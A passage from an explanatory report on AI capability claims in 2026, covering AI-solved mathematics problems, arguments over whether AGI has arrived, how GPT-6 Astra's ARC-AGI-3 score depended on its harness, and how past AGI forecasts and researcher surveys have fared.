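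If Mestre is right, the enzyme system is no less real, and the fact that two teams found it is a reason for more confidence. But Anthropic also made a claim about Claude's ability, and that claim is weaker if people told the agents where to look. Publishing the prompts and transcripts would help settle such disputes. Schmitt did this in his 2025 paper and labelled every paragraph as human- or AI-written, although The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* warns that this takes a lot of time. OpenAI published its agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems it announced in October.

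### Mathematics and other kinds of work

Some forecasters, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, now expect human-level AI sooner, partly because of these results. Whether the results justify this depends on how far success in mathematics carries over to other work.

The best reason to think that solving open problems is evidence of broader ability is that difficult proofs require more than calculation. A model has to choose an approach, abandon it if it fails, borrow ideas from distant subjects and keep a very long argument consistent, and engineers and scientists need the same skills. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model wrote the Lean code for the August results after it had found the arguments, so a finished formal check did not guide it to them. The model also proved a new limit on list-checking circuits, which researchers had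 not asked for, as a step toward another result.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to training reasoning models, since a program can check the answers and a failed proof wastes only computing time. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* argues that AI's abilities depend heavily on whether a question has an easily quantifiable correct answer. In HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, applied this to Yang–Mills, where the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could verify each line. In quantum gravity, physicists have not agreed on what they need to prove, and choosing the right principles is a different task from proving a stated theorem. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens on the subject without getting a realistic theory, according to Defector's *If AI Can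 Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

Even in mathematics, somebody had to pose the problems that language models were said to solve. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, published an open letter warning that AI companies were closing off lines of inquiry without producing new questions or understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

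The results refute Marcus and Davis's 2020 claim that language models learn only correlations between words, as applied to today's models. They are also good evidence about how well models can do other work with a clear goal and a reliable test, including a lot of programming. They are much weaker evidence about jobs in which people disagree about what a good result is, or have to wait months for an experiment. In the month of the Riemann proof, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

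## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived, 2026

Well before the most famous of these mathematical results, several people, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in a 2023 essay, had announced that AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language," so in his view AGI did not depend on a better model.

In January 2026 the investment firm Sequoia Capital announced that "AGI is here, now". Sequoia's *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and gives the example of a company founder asking an agent to find a new employee. The agent learns little from job titles, so it looks for people who have given popular conference talks and narrows the list to one candidate in 31 minutes. Sequoia dated AGI to the arrival of coding agents that could work for long periods and correct their own mistakes. But it did not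 say how often an agent must succeed to count as AGI, and it admitted that agents sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that spring that AGI had been achieved. His standard was an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious, describing himself around the same time as "70 to 80% there".

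### The argument in Nature

The most careful case appeared in February 2026, when the journal Nature published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Erika Johnson summarised it for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* printed extracts for an audience of philosophers. The argument runs as follows:

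1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Individual people are generally intelligent.
2. No person is perfect or can do everything, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect or universal either. It also doesn't have to think as people do, or better than they do.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines the same way, letting evidence accumulate instead of relying on one test.
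4. The evidence comes in three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as winning Olympiad gold medals, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Leading language models have reached the first two, and very few people reach the third.
5. Anyone who thinks that individual people have general intelligence should therefore accept that current language models have it too.

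There was good evidence that language models could converse at a human level. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human.

The second step is sensible, because critics do sometimes demand more of a machine than of a colleague. The first is harder to apply consistently. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen's team defined AGI by what humans can do but then dismissed tasks that need a body as a sign of "anthropocentric bias". The team defended this by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move but was highly intelligent. His example shows that intelligence doesn't require movement, but a system that cannot do physical tasks might still fail at some of what "almost all" covers.

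The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the third step. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible message would converse perfectly without being intelligent, so Maudlin argued that people should also consider how a system produces its behaviour. Maudlin accepted that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. So although the example shows that behaviour cannot define intelligence, behaviour can still be good evidence of it. For instance, a model that solves a problem no one had solved before cannot have looked up the answer.

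Chen's team also addressed the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. They replied that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who takes one. François Chollet defines intelligence by how little experience a learner needs, which leads to the opposite conclusion. Facts about chess players can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by "intelligence".

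### The reply

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accused Chen's team of changing what AGI means. They cited Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They argued that good results on well-known tests are not enough to meet that standard, because developers can train models for the tests and the models may then fail when conditions change slightly.

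They also argued that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The example is less damaging to Chen's team than it looks, because their case rested on the wide range of things models can do, and the pigeons had learned only one.

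A more relevant experiment compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to remain confident. This weakness shows that a test of general intelligence should include questions that the evidence cannot answer. Since the weakness appears in the models' behaviour, it doesn't show that judging intelligence by behaviour is a mistake.

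The economic evidence was their weakest. They cited two 2023 analyses of which tasks AI could perform, but these were too old to cover the models that Chen's team had in mind. Their figure for AI's effect on productivity, a rise of no more than 0.66% in ten years, was a forecast rather than an observation. They also cited MIT NANDA's survey of business projects, which used a small, non-random sample. Even a generally intelligent system could be too new or too expensive to have changed the economy.

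### A definition with a score

In an earlier paper, *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divided human cognition into ten broad, equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. They took the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of how human mental abilities fit together, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. The paper gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Gary Marcus was one of its many co-authors.

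Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, because a model stops learning once its developer has finished training it. The ten abilities are weighted equally, so that zero lowers a model's total by only ten points. GPT-5 must therefore have averaged about 63% on the other nine, and a model with perfect scores on all nine would get 90%. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in almost any job, so a system could score 90% and still be far from human level in practice.

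The weights are debatable, but anyone who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate. Readers can also see which abilities are missing, which they can't learn from a simple announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. "Welcome to the AGI era," Brockman told journalists at a briefing, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a more direct statement from another interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

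Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI had not formally claimed in its launch materials that AGI had arrived. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" but did not call it AGI.

Three days later Huang posted "AGI has arrived". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted that he offered no definition or further evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* pointed out that he had said much the same in March. By his own account, then, Astra could not have been the first AGI. Marcus, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

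Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the term AGI days before the launch, although the company's president went on to announce that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was "sort of" here or "close, at least".

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Brockman's most striking evidence was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the version of Chollet's benchmark that ARC Prize had introduced that March.

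ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game's first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, which later levels combine with new ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

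*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

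The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, h, and compares it with the number the model used, a:

level score = (h / a)²

Suppose the median person needs 20 actions to complete a level. A model that uses 20 gets 100% for the level, one that uses 40 gets 25%, and one that uses 100 gets 4%. The test stops a model that exceeds five times the human figure. A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the median, but not enough to make up for levels it fails to complete. Later levels count for more, so a player who completes the first three of five levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game.

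Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and within weeks Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

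### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra on a set of unpublished games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. This harness let the model write notes to itself and read them on later turns, but discarded the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept that reasoning from one request to the next and summarised the conversation when it grew too long. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

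OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Sol had run with the standard harness, while Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness and two changed settings. A footnote explained Astra's setup, but a reader who looked only at the table would have thought that the whole difference came from the model. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without a warning.

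A fair comparison changes the model and keeps the harness the same. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the harness it had used for Astra, according to a comment by intenex on a programmers' forum. This gives four figures:

| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The misleading comparison is between the old model with the standard harness, at 7.8%, and the new model with the harness that keeps reasoning, at 99.9%, a rise of 92 points. The new model added 55 points with the standard harness and about 70 with the other. It therefore accounts for roughly 60–75% of the advertised rise, and the change of harness accounts for the rest. TNW's headline was too strong, since both the harness and the model mattered, and TNW itself described the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%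 as an enormous jump.

The harness had a surprisingly large effect on Astra's score. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. Keeping the reasoning also saved money, because Astra did not have to work out each game again after every move. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

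### Is it fair to let a model keep its reasoning?

OpenAI had argued for this before it released Astra. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how Sol had to work out the game again on each turn, because it could see a list of its past moves and brief notes but not the plans that had led to those moves. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI said it used the same settings in its own products.

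The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position, because ARC Prize's human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A model that keeps its reasoning between moves is therefore playing under conditions closer to theirs.

ARC Prize had a good reason for its original rule: a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of how to win, and the score then partly measures that knowledge. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness to help models with a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another game.

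The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. This is a sensible standard, and the Provider Adapter seems to meet it. Any developer who pays to use OpenAI's models can use the same features, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. The adapter does make it harder to compare companies' results, because each company manages its models' memory differently, and nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the adapter carries forward.

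ARC Prize now publishes both results. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, relying on its own notes. This is a reasonable requirement for a very capable system, but ARC Prize never imposed it on people.

### Fewer actions than the median person

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with successful players. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even once they could solve the games, but it acknowledged that Astra had disproved this.

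ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played and found that it invented a shorthand for each game, using a few symbols to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in sequence. This suggests that Astra had worked out the rules, because random moves would not have produced such plans or so few wasted actions.

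The comparison leaves out some differences between Astra and the human players. Only actions in the game count, so Astra could reason at any length between moves without affecting its score. People had about 20 minutes per game, and ARC Prize paid them a $5 bonus for each one they solved, so they had a reason to finish quickly rather than to save moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, if the hidden set still contained the 55 games described in March. A person cost about $13 before the bonus.

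The number of actions also does not show how much Astra had learned before it saw the games. Chollet's definition accounts for earlier knowledge and experience, and *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games. OpenAI stated that its two settings did not specifically target the benchmark, but that statement did not cover Astra's training. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the games, though outsiders cannot rule it out.

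ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had already warned when it introduced the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard in response to Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, but much of what people do has neither. For example, a new manager of a struggling department has to decide what it should achieve before working out how.

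### ARC-AGI-3 by November

Other companies caught up quickly. The table combines the scores above with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
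| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that scores come from either the standard harness or a Provider Adapter, but its list of results doesn't show which was used for each score. The GPT-6 score comes from the Provider Adapter. The other scores near 100% probably also come from harnesses that keep the model's reasoning, so they should not be compared with the standard scores from July.

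Eight months after ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-3 as the only unsaturated test of its kind, it no longer separates the best models from one another, though it still separates them from smaller ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How much better was Astra at other things?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found no overall improvement over Sol. On its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and about five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own launch table gave the two nearly equal scores as 61.2 and 60.9.

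Although the average was flat, individual scores changed a lot in both directions. On the company's test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, and it did better on long office projects. But it did worse than Sol on a test of work from 44 occupations, and on customer support for a bank, scientific programming and questions about long documents. It also cost about 75% more per task.

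OpenAI's own results were just as uneven. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks, compared with 18.1% for Sol. On a set of scientific computing problems, it scored 64.6% to Sol's 22.4%, but on LifeSciBench, a biology test, it scored only 60.3% to Sol's 59.9%. Astra was much better than Sol at some kinds of work, particularly those in which a model has to act and adapt over many steps.

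Some of OpenAI's figures also changed after publication. According to TNW, Fortune's Emily Forlini found five altered scores by comparing saved copies of the launch page. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two other scores for Anthropic's models went up.

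Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions until it likes the result. At least one change has a more innocent explanation. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in OpenAI's draft for journalists to 99.9% on the published page. ARC Prize's results show that both were real scores at different effort settings, and OpenAI said it reported the best score at any setting.

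The hallucination rate is harder to assess because OpenAI did not publish the number of questions. With 500 questions, chance alone could easily move a rate of 4.2% by almost two points. With 5,000, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about half a point, so a fall to 2% would need another explanation. OpenAI told Fortune that most tests vary by a few percentage points, which is a good reason to publish the number of questions along with the score.

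### Did Astra meet any stated definition?

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and journal on the subject, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. It therefore compared Astra's results with many definitions and tests that researchers had proposed, and concluded that there was no generally accepted test. The older proposals include the Turing test, a "coffee test" in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and an "employment test" based on human jobs. The Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test. It also warned against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI had announced that month, since a more capable internal model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra had helped to check.

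Astra's published results do not show that it met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's table includes no human scores for either, so readers cannot tell whether Astra did better than a person would. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition also depends on a judgement about which work is valuable.

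If AGI means a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, whether Astra qualifies depends on what it still could not do. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra could not. He gave no examples, so this was a prediction rather than evidence. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. The second complaint is that Astra was not superhuman, which a human-level system doesn't have to be.

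Earlier models already met the standard for AGI that Chen's team set out in Nature, so by that standard AGI arrived before Astra's launch. Memory is the obvious obstacle to Astra meeting the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI had given Astra an experimental way to keep notes and search its earlier work during long programming jobs. Anyone applying the Hendrycks test would have to decide whether searching old notes counts as remembering.

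Marcus preferred a harder standard. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy head, had made a bet about ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. A system that did the other seven would still need to do one of these three, and almost no human could do any of them. Forrester, a research company, was right that these three look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

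In comments on Astra quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was already doubtful for the proof task, since OpenAI's models had written the Lean code for the ten mathematical results announced in August. But the task covers arbitrary proofs, so a few dozen successes might not satisfy him. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, but the benchmark's games are far simpler than commercial ones.

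### Who decides?

Nobody has the authority to declare that AGI exists. Altman said such a declaration would have no significance, although the term had appeared in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Walsh doubted there would ever be a single test, because "general" covers too much. Johnson argued that, without a stable definition, nobody could properly judge whether Astra was AGI.

Johnson's conclusion is right about the word but too pessimistic about the claims people make with it. People who define the word can say what would satisfy their definition, and others can check. Huang's three words gave others nothing to check, but ARC Prize said how it would score its games and what a perfect score would not prove six months before Astra got one.

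When Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks, Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts. Marcus had written the tasks almost two years earlier, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But he had also put his name to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires much less than a Nobel-worthy discovery, and a sceptic with two standards can choose whichever one the latest model fails. His bet with Brundage does have a deadline, the end of 2027.

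## How dated forecasts of AGI have fared

Most predictions about AGI are much harder to check than the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Their bet names ten tasks and a deadline, so they will know by the end of 2027 which of them has won.

### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast needs a date, a definition and a probability before anyone can score it. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, and if its terms are undefined, both sides can claim to have won, as the argument over Astra showed. The probability matters because many forecasts say only that something "could" or "may" happen, which commits the speaker to very little, so someone who says that AGI could arrive as early as 2026 can still claim to have been right if it arrives in 2060.

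A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting because unlikely things happen, so a useful track record needs many questions.

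Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked the work.) Forecasting sites also have to define "AGI" by conditions that somebody can verify. These narrower definitions are easier to meet, so the sites' dates are probably earlier than those in surveys that use broader definitions.

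### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders have made some claims that are specific enough to check, at least roughly:

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" | Probably 2025, at most two years | False |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true for programming, unproven elsewhere |
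| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | False in general, true at Anthropic by its own account |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Late |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

In April 2024, Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AGI would arrive "probably next year, within two years". People often shorten this to "AGI by 2025", but his outer limit was April 2026. He was still wrong. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary members of the public could solve. At Davos that January, Musk had already said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. This put his outer limit 20 months later than in the forecast he had made 21 months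 earlier.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", though programmers would still have to specify what the code should do. That autumn, Google's parent company said AI was generating nearly half of Google's code, so the forecast was false for the industry. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. A securities filing a year later gave a firmer figure, reporting that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. Amodei had generalized to the whole industry from a company whose share was always likely to be unusually high, because it develops the model and its engineers use it all day.

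Altman's forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, because he said only that people "may" see the first such agents in 2025. Customers were certainly using coding agents for work that year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. This revenue shows that customers found the agent worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more they produced with it.

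Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is the boldest still open. Amodei prefers this term to AGI and uses it for systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. He wrote in October 2024 that such systems could come as early as 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that at Davos in January 2026 he expected models at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years. His dates have slipped much less than Musk's. OpenAI's model met his standard in mathematics by solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but his forecast was about most fields.

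### Sceptics and forecasters who expected too little

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because he believed that no text explains this. Later language models answered such questions easily.

Marcus did better in January 2025, when he correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, regardless of what Musk said. But this was a fairly safe forecast. Someone who had made the same prediction every January since Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast would have an excellent record but would not have warned anyone of any coming development.

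The best evidence of underestimation comes from forecasts given as probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants included "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions on other topics, and specialists in subjects such as AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

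One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. The table shows the probability each group had given to this and to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
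| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that participants underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters". The four results are not independent, since one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused all of them. Although the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Superforecasters usually assume that things will change slowly, which may have made them less accurate on AI because it was changing quickly.

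Two prominent writers on AI risk had discussed the same Olympiad challenge a few months earlier. *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as putting the chance of AI meeting it at 16% or more. Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance to a narrower event, that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's forecast is still hard to score, because a Google system solved the hardest problem of 2024 but needed much longer than contestants are allowed, and the gold-standard models of 2025 missed that year's hardest problem.

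Some forecasts about AI put milestones too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The researchers had expected AI to provide telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, and Asterisk judged that it had not. They had also expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by about mid-2020, which it managed in 2021. Asterisk calls its grading hard and subjective, and people could easily disagree about what counts as doing something "as well as a person".

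Even people who followed the field closely underestimated progress in 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. In November METR, the research group that measures time horizons, estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

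### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

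Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 make it possible to see how opinion changed:

| Survey | Participants | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last column gives forecasts for a different question, which asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, but Grace's team had divided them at random. Those in the second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have reminded them of practical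 difficulties. The team doesn't know what caused the gap. People can therefore cite the same survey as evidence that researchers expect human-level AI soon or that they don't.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the participants named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The published date combines both groups' answers.

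These effects are larger than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023, but they can't explain it, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings. Even the half that gave later dates in 2023 expected a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The larger 2023 sample included researchers from four more venues, but their opinions were similar to the rest, so the change shows that researchers changed their minds in the year ChatGPT came out.

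Researchers became more optimistic about AI as a whole, but their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates by 2023.

In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result has no date and covers only one route, so a respondent could have expected AGI in 2028 from a new method, yet people often quote it as a prediction that AGI is far away. It will also be hard to score, because developers keep changing their methods and nobody has defined which ones count as "current".

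The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a recurring survey panel, and published the first results in November 2025. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months later, which gives the first group a Brier score of about 0.04 and the second 0.49. The first group's forecast doesn't show that they foresaw the event, since it allowed 15 years for a solution.

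### The Metaculus median

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines and later scores. It has two main questions about AGI, and people often confuse them.

Metaculus's older question is about "weak" AGI, a single system that can do several things an educated person finds easy, including exploring all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In early 2020, before GPT-3, the median forecast was 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

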